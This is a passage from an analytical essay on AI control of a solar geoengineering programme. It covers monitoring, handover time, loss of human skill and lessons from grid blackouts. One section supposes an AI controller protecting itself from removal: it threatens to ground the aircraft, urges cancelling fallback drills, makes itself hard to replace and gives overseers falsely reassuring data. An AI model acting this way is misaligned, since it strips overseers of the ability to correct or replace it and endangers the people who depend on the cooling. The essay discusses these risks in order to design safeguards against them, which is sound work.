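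The models also returned with a new safety filter from Anthropic. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. A similar change could stop a climate controller from running part of its own code. Operators should test a returning controller alongside the fallback before letting it direct aircraft again.

### Faults that stay hidden for years

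The handover time starts when the AI is removed. If the AI is faulty, people must notice the fault first, and the weather doesn't reliably reveal it. Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment*, studied ten runs of the ARISE-SAI simulation, in which aerosol injections hold the global temperature steady. Each run started from slightly different conditions, so the weather developed differently. For each place, they calculated the temperature trend in the decade before the injections began and in the decade after. They counted a rise of more than 0.1°C per decade as warming.

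In one run, 49% of the world's land warmed during the first ten years of injections, even though the programme was working as designed. Between 10% and 55% of the world's people lived in places that warmed, depending on the run. Beijing stopped warming in one run, went from cooling to warming in another, and warmed throughout in a third. Across broad areas of several continents, at least one of those ten years was hotter than any of the previous 20.

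Keys and colleagues call this "perceived failure". They found that it was at least as likely as not to affect a large population in the biggest economies, the countries best able to pay for SAI. People there might demand the removal of an AI that was working properly. That mistake would do little harm if the programme had a good fallback, but without one, a few hot summers could lead a government to interrupt the cooling needlessly.

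The same natural variation could hide a real fault. Suppose the AI in the example delivered 10% less cooling than it reported. After ten years, the planet would be less than 0.1°C warmer than it should be, and the global temperature varies by about that much from one year to the next. *Detecting sulphate aerosol geoengineering with different methods* reports that the time needed to detect the effect of SAI depends heavily on the statistical filter used, and that detection may be harder for rainfall and for individual regions.

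These results apply most strongly to a young programme. Keys and colleagues studied only the first decade, when the particles were masking little warming, and relied mainly on ten runs of one model. They found a similar pattern in GLENS, which assumed much higher emissions. In a mature programme, a fault that removed half the cooling would be obvious within a few years. A small error, or one that mainly moved rainfall from one country to another, could go unnoticed for much longer.

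### Measuring the particles independently

Engineers can find many faults faster by measuring the particles than by waiting for effects on the weather. Waxman and colleagues propose starting with a pilot phase that adds well under 0.3 watts per square metre of forcing. During this phase, operators would show they can predict where the particles go and how much light they reflect. Later, monitoring would have to detect an imbalance of 0.2 watts per square metre between the hemispheres.

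Their paper treats the monitoring equipment as part of the SAI system, along with the particles and the aircraft. A company that supplied the whole system, or an AI that ran it, would therefore be checking its own work.

Yahav and colleagues want states to agree on how much forcing the particles should exert at each latitude and time, and to verify it without relying on the operator. Any state with suitable instruments could measure the particles' mass, altitude, latitude and size, and calculate the forcing from these. Satellites that observe sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere can measure the particle layer to within about 5%, and each system costs $150–300 million. That would be accurate enough to reveal the 10% shortfall in the example long before thermometers could. The measurements would go into a public database.

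They also propose that manufacturers tag the particles with small amounts of harmless trace elements or isotopes, in proportions that identify each batch. Twenty markers, each at one of ten levels, would give 10²⁰ possible labels. A second signature, known only to the coordinating authority and approved laboratories, would show which factory had made the particles. Aircraft or balloons could collect particles from the stratosphere, and a laboratory could trace them to their source even after winds had mixed them with others.

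Yahav and colleagues designed the tags mainly to catch states that cheat, but the tags would also work on an AI. Inspectors could compare the samples with the AI's flight records. If the records listed batches that never turned up in the stratosphere, or turned up at the wrong latitudes, something would be wrong with the flights or the records. After a removal, the same samples would help engineers choose the right starting value for the formula. None of this would work if the AI also ran the laboratories and the database.

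Like the direct measurements that Waxman and colleagues propose, the method can't show whether the plan was good. Yahav and colleagues base compliance on forcing because its effects on rainfall are so uncertain. If a state blamed a drought on the programme, the first question would be whether the forcing had stayed within the agreed limits. An AI that stayed within those limits would pass the check even if it chose a pattern that was bad for the Sahel. To catch such a choice, people would need to have their own climate models and keep using them.

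The measurements are also in doubt. Waxman and colleagues want instruments that can detect a change of 0.3 watts per square metre in the planet's overall energy balance. Yahav and colleagues put the detection threshold for that kind of measurement at 0.7 or more, which is one reason they prefer to measure the particles. The tags are also unproven. One goal of the second phase of trials proposed in the paper is to show that the tags survive in the stratosphere and that laboratories can identify them correctly.

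Both papers come largely from Stardust, which hopes to sell such a system. Three of the four people who wrote *From Particles to Policy* work there. The fourth, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University who declares in the paper that he consults for the company. (He is not Eli Waxman, the other paper's first author.) The paper also favours the company's product by saying that the approach depends on manufactured particles rather than sulphates. The tags do depend on manufactured particles, but satellites have measured natural sulphate in the stratosphere for decades. Governments could pay for independent monitoring whichever particles they chose, with or without Stardust.

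Measurement also cannot make anyone act. Yahav and colleagues concede this in their account of the treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty's network of more than 300 stations detected all six North Korean tests, but the treaty has never come into force because key states have not ratified it. Clear evidence that an AI controller was failing would likewise lead to its removal only if somebody had both the authority and the will to remove it.

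Yahav and colleagues think that if injections dropped unexpectedly, monitoring would give operators about a year to bring in reserve particles before surface temperatures responded. That estimate is too long for the programme they describe. According to the models in the earlier example, a complete stop with 2.5 watts per square metre masked would cause 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming within a year. A failure in one hemisphere would exceed the proposed tolerance in about a month.

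### Ending the cooling to get rid of the AI

If people could not replace the AI, they might end the cooling instead. A sudden stop would risk termination shock. Waxman and colleagues require a phase-down of "years to a decade", which is too short for a large programme, as explained earlier.

By the measure used in the earlier example, the programme that Yahav and colleagues describe would be masking about 1.25°C of warming. Phasing it out at Parker and Irvine's pace of 50 years per degree would take more than 60 years. If the operators finished in ten years, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C in that time, three and a half times the recommended limit. The requirement only specifies what the equipment must be able to do, so operators would be free to go more slowly.

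During those 60 years of slow phase-out, someone would still have to keep the cooling balanced between the hemispheres, respond to eruptions and organise a shrinking fleet. If only the AI could do this, people would depend on it until the phase-out ended. If people could do it themselves, they could have removed the AI at the start and kept the cooling. A fast shutdown would end the dependence within a day, but it would cause a termination shock.

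Waxman and colleagues set requirements for ending the cooling but none for changing the controller. Such a requirement could set a maximum handover time based on how much warming the programme was masking. Operators could prove they met this limit during the pilot phase, when a failed handover would do almost no harm, and again each time the programme grew.

### Could an AI use the dependence to protect itself?

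An AI that is only a tool may be hard to replace. An AI agent with goals of its own might also try to prevent its removal, because it could not pursue those goals once people had switched it off. If it ran a climate programme, it could threaten to stop the cooling if people tried to remove it.

Researchers disagree about whether loss of control requires an AI like this. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers AI systems that nobody controls any longer and where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, such as people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose essential skills or cannot agree to shut it off. Chin and colleagues go further and argue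 that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. An obedient controller that nobody could replace would fit both accounts, although strictly speaking it would still be under someone's control.

In the adversarial case, the AI would threaten to ground the aircraft if anyone tried to remove it. Yahav and colleagues list a threat to stop injecting among the ways one state might try to coerce others. An AI's threat would work only if it could keep the aircraft grounded for longer than the buffer period and people believed that it would.

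Parker and Irvine's answer to a hostile state also applies here. No single party can end the cooling if many parties can maintain it. If the AI grounded its aircraft, people who had a fallback ready could launch others. They would also have time to cut the AI's access to the fleet, because the planet would lose only 8% of the particles in the first month. Carrying out the threat would give people a strong reason to remove the AI and leave it with little to bargain with. In terms of the handover condition, the threat is empty as long as H is less than B.

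This answer is weaker if there are few backup fleets. Yahav and colleagues put the cost of their full-scale programme at $100 billion a year, eight times the running cost that Parker and Irvine assumed, and expect that only a few states could start one. Most of that cost is for the manufactured particles, so a backup fleet could save money by using sulphur, but it would still need hundreds of aircraft. And if every fleet used the same AI, several fleets would give no protection against it.

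How quickly people could take over would depend largely on the design of the aircraft. A human pilot with a paper map can take off regardless of the controller's orders, but if the fleet is 2,000 uncrewed aircraft that accept only commands signed by the controller, engineers might need months to change the software. An AI that could damage the aircraft would be more dangerous still, because the handover would take as long as building a new fleet. Operators can guard against these risks by keeping the keys that authorise flights, and the means to override the flight software, under human control and off the AI's network.

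An AI might do better by quietly making itself harder to replace than by making threats. It could recommend cancelling practice runs of the fallback because they disturb the temperature, or switch to complicated schedules that only it could update. It could also give its overseers reassuring data. There is some evidence that AI agents can behave this way. Researchers have seen agents act deceptively and resist shutdown, and agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them.

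The AI could do some of these things without hostile goals. A program that scores points for keeping the temperature on target would lose points whenever people practised flying without it, so it would learn to advise against practice. Its overseers might agree, because each cancelled exercise would save money and improve the results. They can prevent this by fixing the exercise dates in advance and leaving the exercises out of the score.

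Plans for stopping a dangerous AI would also have to keep the cooling going. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading or shut down nuclear reactors. In an SAI programme, grounding the aircraft would start the buffer period, so the circuit breaker should instead disconnect the AI and switch to the last trusted schedule. Engineers would have to build and test this circuit breaker before the programme grew large.

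For the most severe adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. That would probably ground an SAI fleet too, even if the AI being contained had no role in the climate programme. He argues that leaders will be readier to order such a shutdown if they know society can survive it, and he calls for more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power. If the planet also depended on daily flights to the stratosphere, leaders would have another reason to hesitate, and the AI could benefit from that hesitation.

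## Do people lose the ability to run what a machine runs for them?

Fallback operation needs people who can do the AI's work. If they have forgotten how, or never learned, the handover could take years instead of weeks, however good the written instructions are.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The staff must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, without the everyday practice that would prepare them to do so.

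Bainbridge warned that an expert operator who has only watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator can change a setting in a few moves and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings back and forth. Knowledge fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

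Monitoring the machine is also hard. People can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff are poorly placed to judge those decisions. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them.

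She recommended something similar as official policy, with operators running the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If that was impractical, they should practise on a simulator. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault they haven't thought of, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

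Bainbridge was most concerned about processes that people have to keep stable because they cannot simply shut them down, such as an aircraft in flight. An SAI programme that masks a lot of warming is also such a process, but a much slower one. She also found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, and the staff of an SAI programme would have weeks or months. Even if they were out of practice, they could look things up and ask for help, if somebody still knew the answers.

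### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two of them ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, but the group mostly controlled the aircraft well. Flying towards the airport without the aids, the pilots left the assigned course once in 48 attempts.

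The pilots did much worse at navigation. None of them ever practised navigating by the older radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Fifteen could still tune the equipment, but four failed to set the final course printed on their charts, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one finished without any of the errors the researchers counted.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors without telling the pilots. All 16 noticed something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots triggered it at least four times.

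Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so they could only infer that the skills had declined. Their results are consistent with those of a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising faults.

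Staff who took over an SAI programme would mostly need the skills that fade faster, such as keeping track of where the particles were, noticing when an instrument was wrong, and deciding what to do next. Aviation rules already set a shorter limit for skills like these. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers in clear weather, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. A government could similarly require a climate programme's staff to run it themselves at least every six months.

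Practice doesn't always help. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airlines at least sometimes trained them to deal with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect the training covered only a few familiar faults. Drills for a climate programme should therefore include faults the staff don't expect.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

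The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the date of each examination determined whether it was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

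The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did 47% of their examinations without AI, so regular unaided work did not prevent the decline.

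The detection rate may have fallen for other reasons. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload may have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

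A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
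|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a small change.

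Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once people stop using AI. The studies also used different AI products and counted different growths, so this explanation needs testing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not yet establish how large or lasting such effects are.

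If the explanation is correct, staff would keep their skills better by working without AI for months at a time than by switching back and forth every day. A climate programme could rotate its staff so that some are always partway through a long period of manual work.

### Skills that people never acquire

An experienced doctor or pilot who gets out of practice may recover their skills quickly, but someone who has always worked with AI might never have learned them.

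Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

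How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so people who learn better anyway may have chosen to ask about concepts. The assistant was GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do the whole job.

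*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 members of the public. In the largest, people worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers took away without warning before the last three problems. They solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who never had the assistant. People who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The experiment shows that a short period of help can make people perform worse on their own immediately afterwards, but it is weak evidence about professionals who use AI for many years.

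Tests without AI may help identify people who are still learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, people whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users linked to the rosters of two major contests that forbid AI, probably because such contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Candidates for the fallback staff of a climate programme could take a similar test.

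Without such tests, managers might not notice a problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing monitoring tracks how people use the skills they have much better than it tracks whether newcomers are gaining new ones. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. In a climate programme, temperatures could stay on target for decades while the number of people able to run the programme without the AI fell to zero.

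### After fifty years

Suppose an AI takes over an SAI programme in its tenth year, when the youngest person who has run it by hand is 25. By year 30 that person is 45 and may have moved into management. By year 50 they are 65 and about to retire, leaving nobody who has run the programme without AI. If the AI had been in charge from the start, nobody would ever have had that experience. Bainbridge saw an early version of this in the 1980s, when former manual operators supervised the first automated plants with skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

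No study has followed a workforce for nearly that long, so this is an extrapolation. Some of the necessary skills would survive. Airlines would still train pilots and mechanics, and any numerate person could learn the feedback formula in a few days. The skills most at risk are the ones nobody outside the programme uses, such as scheduling 2,000 aircraft for flights to the stratosphere or recognising when a climate model's output is wrong.

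People could relearn these skills, but it would take time. Suppose practised staff need two months to restore most of the flights, and staff who have only read the manuals need a year. In the earlier example, the buffer period was about a year with 1°C of warming masked and four or five months with 3°C masked. The practised staff would finish in time in both cases. The others would barely manage in the first and would be far too late in the second, unless the aircraft could keep flying to the old schedule.

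Practising manual operation would reduce cooling only slightly. If staff ran everything by hand for one month a year and managed only 70% of the usual flights, the programme would deliver 2.5% less cooling over the year. If the programme were masking 1°C of warming, the loss would be about 0.025°C, and extra flights in the other months could make up for it. Practising only the choice of injection rates would lose almost no cooling.

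Governments could also pay for a parallel human team to work out its own injection schedule each month without seeing the AI's. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the team would learn little if nobody ever used its schedules, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The aircraft should therefore fly the team's schedule for part of each year. Because the weather is an unreliable guide to the results, the team would have to learn from particle measurements and, for the effects on rainfall, from climate models.

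Breast cancer screening gives some idea of how much extra work a parallel team involves. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% compared with the standard method, in which radiologists read each scan twice. A clinic that kept the full human reading to preserve its radiologists' skills would therefore do about 1.8 times as much reading as it needed to. Its patients could also be worse off, because the AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the standard ones found 5.0.

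A climate programme could afford this more easily, because it would spend most of its money on particles and aircraft. A thousand extra staff at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, or 0.2% of the $100 billion that Yahav and colleagues estimate for a full-scale programme. Marine cloud brightening would need a larger team for its size, because it involves daily decisions about spraying.

### Who would keep paying for the human team?

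Even a cheap team needs someone to defend its budget for fifty years, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect that support to fade. It argues that governments and economies serve people reasonably well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without human work. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the state would have less reason to do so, and people would find it harder to change course by voting.

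A climate programme that needs thousands of planners and engineers has to keep them willing to work. They can strike, resign or tell a newspaper that something is wrong. A government that wanted to use the programme against its neighbours would have to persuade these workers to help. An AI that did their jobs would remove this check, even if it obeyed every order.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for a job because they expect AI to take it over. Few students would spend years learning to design injection schedules if they thought an AI would soon do it better. The shortage of experts would then become a reason to bring in the AI. Competition could have a similar effect, because a supplier that dropped its human team could charge less.

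Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice all this, companies that profit from replacing workers will use their money to influence politics and public opinion against stopping it. That is a serious worry for a whole economy, but a climate programme is easier to protect because it would probably have only a few government customers, and they could require a human team in the contract.

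Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory of disempowerment includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also argue, organise and resist, so the path to disempowerment could branch or reverse. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and describe people sliding towards catastrophe without any real opposition.

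The objection is strong here because solar geoengineering already has determined opponents, and many of them would probably distrust an AI controller even more. They might force governments to keep human staff. But Jedlička also counts lock-in among the social forces that shape how people adopt AI, and the timing of any resistance would matter. Protests in year 15 could save the human team while its members still knew the work, but if protests persuaded a government to switch off the AI in year 50, there would be no experienced staff to take over.

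## What do electricity grids show about dependence on automated control?

An electricity grid has to run continuously, and automatic equipment took over its fastest processes from people long ago. Most of that equipment is simple and involves no AI. Grids occasionally fail, and investigators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to generate almost exactly as much as customers are using at any moment. An imbalance shows up in the frequency, the number of times per second that the current alternates. It should be 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If a power station fails, the other generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their own spinning parts and slow down as a result. The frequency then changes at the rate

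df/dt = −f · P / (2E)

where f is the frequency, P is the missing power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Suppose an isolated European grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses a 1-gigawatt power station. The frequency starts to fall by 50 × 1 / (2 × 100) = 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz in about four seconds. At that point, grids in continental Europe start cutting off some customers automatically to save the rest.

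Several kinds of control prevent this, each slower than the one before. The times are typical of continental Europe.

| Time | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | Automatic controllers at power stations and batteries | Measure the frequency and adjust their own output |
| Up to about 5 minutes | A central computer | Sends new instructions to selected power stations |
| Minutes | Control room staff | Start reserve power stations, switch lines, phone neighbouring operators |
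| Hours to a day ahead | Markets and scheduling software | Decide which power stations will run, based on forecasts |

The controllers at the power stations respond in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the grid's frequency and 50 Hz. This is like the first term in the feedback formula for aerosol injection. They stop the frequency from falling further but leave it slightly too low. The central computer also uses a running total of past errors, like the formula's second term, and this brings the frequency back to 50 Hz. Both calculations are simple enough to do on paper, but people couldn't do them fast enough to control the grid.

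### Why renewables and batteries need more automation

Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations have heavy spinning generators. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Inverters add no spinning energy, although engineers can program some of them to imitate its effect. If renewables halved the stored energy in the example, the frequency would fall twice as fast and reach 49 Hz in two seconds.

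Batteries can help because they can change their output in a fraction of a second, much faster than a steam turbine. But only an automatic controller can adjust them that quickly. The number of devices is also growing, and staff can't phone a million homes with solar panels the way they can phone a hundred power stations.

Cutting emissions makes a grid more dependent on automation, but not necessarily on AI. An inverter can follow a fixed rule that adjusts its output according to the frequency or voltage it measures. This does not require a central computer or machine learning.

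### What AI does in control rooms

Most of the AI that grid operators describe makes forecasts or gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control room staff real-time recommendations. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, concluded from its own trials that AI has enormous potential but will take time to achieve it.

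Local electricity companies similarly use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Uneven results and the difficulty of auditing AI have kept them from using it more widely. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that companies in New York also use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

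For decades, software has chosen which power stations run, usually through conventional optimisation. Engineers specify the costs and physical limits, and the program finds the cheapest schedule within those limits. Learned systems that switch parts of a national grid without anyone's approval are still mainly found in research. That may change, as the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

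On the four-step scale of delegation, most grid AI only advises. Losing it would usually cost money rather than cause a blackout. Suppose an AI predicts solar output with a typical error of 3%, and the older method has an error of 5%. On a day with 20 gigawatts of solar power, going back to the older method would raise the typical error from 600 to 1,000 megawatts. The operator would have to keep several hundred more megawatts of other generation ready. That would be expensive but possible, unless the owners of those power stations had closed them because the AI's forecasts were so good.

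In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission decided to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026), citing the risk of a "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, 2026). The American agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn in joint guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, that a model of an industrial process may become less accurate over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures. They recommend keeping people involved in decisions and building in failsafes, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

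### Training a program to run a grid

The French transmission operator RTE has tested how much more of grid control AI could take over. Since 2019 it and its partners have run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs control a simulated grid. A program has to keep customers supplied as demand and generation change. If a line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload.

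The organisers wanted programs to make better use of a cheap remedy, changing the grid's topology, which operators do by rearranging the connections inside a substation so that power takes a different route. This is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. If a substation has two busbars (the conductors that join its lines together) and ten lines or other elements that can connect to either, there are 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. Ten such substations have about 10²⁷ combined arrangements. The organisers wrote in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that nobody could yet control topology optimally on a large scale, and they hoped that reinforcement learning might.

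*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes the early results. The 2019 contest used a grid with 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. The winning program first imitated example decisions, then improved by trial and error. In 2020 the organisers moved to a grid with 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators. One successful team that year used evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a program and favours the changes that score well. The organisers called the results encouraging.

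These grids were still small compared with a national grid, which has thousands of lines. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described the research as "still in its infancy" and noted that competitors had partly tailored their methods to the rules of each contest. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts ideas from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. The German energy company EnBW supported the research.

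A program that performs well in these contests could still be easy to replace. It routes power on a timescale of minutes, while simpler controllers keep the grid's frequency steady from second to second. If it failed, staff could go back to routes they already knew, probably at a higher cost.

### Ohio, 2003: an alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the start of the blackout to the company FirstEnergy in northern Ohio.

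At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without alerting anyone, and the staff didn't notice for more than an hour. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but the staff trusted their own screens, which showed nothing wrong. At 16:05 a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected. The failures then spread across the region in about seven minutes and cut off roughly 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some places in the United States had no power for up to four days. Operators might have prevented the spread by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05.

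The alarm software was conventional. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes a fault in four million lines of code. But NERC, the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, concluded in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the blackout was caused by the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. It rejected the idea that the alarm processor or a tree was the cause.

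The silent failure at FirstEnergy left staff nominally in charge but unaware that they needed to act. The same could happen in a climate programme if the AI ran the monitoring. Independent measurements would help only if staff believed them. FirstEnergy's staff received independent warnings by phone but still relied on the failed system.

### Ukraine, 2015: switching the power back on by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. The attacks began within 30 minutes of each other and cut power to about 225,000 customers. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attack started at about 15:35 and disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

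The attackers also wiped parts of the companies' hard drives so that computers would not restart, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. The companies restored power by sending staff to the substations to operate equipment by hand, as CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* describes.

The companies lost their automated controls but successfully fell back on manual operation, because the breakers still had manual switches and staff knew how to use them. If the breakers had accepted only electronic commands, the outage would have lasted much longer.

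The companies could supply power without their computers, but manual operation was still a poor substitute. US government investigators found that all three had restored power but were still running "under constrained operations", according to Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages*. Neither the companies nor the attackers used AI in this incident, and the attackers relied on stolen passwords and malicious software.

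### Spain and Portugal, 2025: controls that were too slow

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel's 49 members came from operators and regulators. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

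Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage. Generators can absorb it and lower the voltage, as can devices called shunt reactors.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Many Spanish wind and solar plants had to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Whenever they generated less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.

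| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
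| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops carrying power |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first of these disconnections. Spain had more shunt reactors available, but staff had to decide to switch them on and then do so manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automating the reactors.

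The grid's automatic defences also failed to save it. They cut off customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page report, explains that engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. The problem this time was excessive voltage, which cutting off customers does not fix and can make worse by leaving the lines even more lightly loaded. An AI controller trained on familiar emergencies could similarly respond to an unfamiliar one with measures that don't help or that make it worse.

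The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its equipment had worked correctly and that certain power stations had failed to control voltage as the rules required. The panel also found that some conventional power stations had fallen short, but it criticised the manual reactors, weak rules for power stations, and a Spanish voltage limit so high that generators had little or no margin before they disconnected. Low stored energy in spinning machines was not the cause. Red Eléctrica put it above the recommended level, and the panel's simulations showed that more of it would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe.

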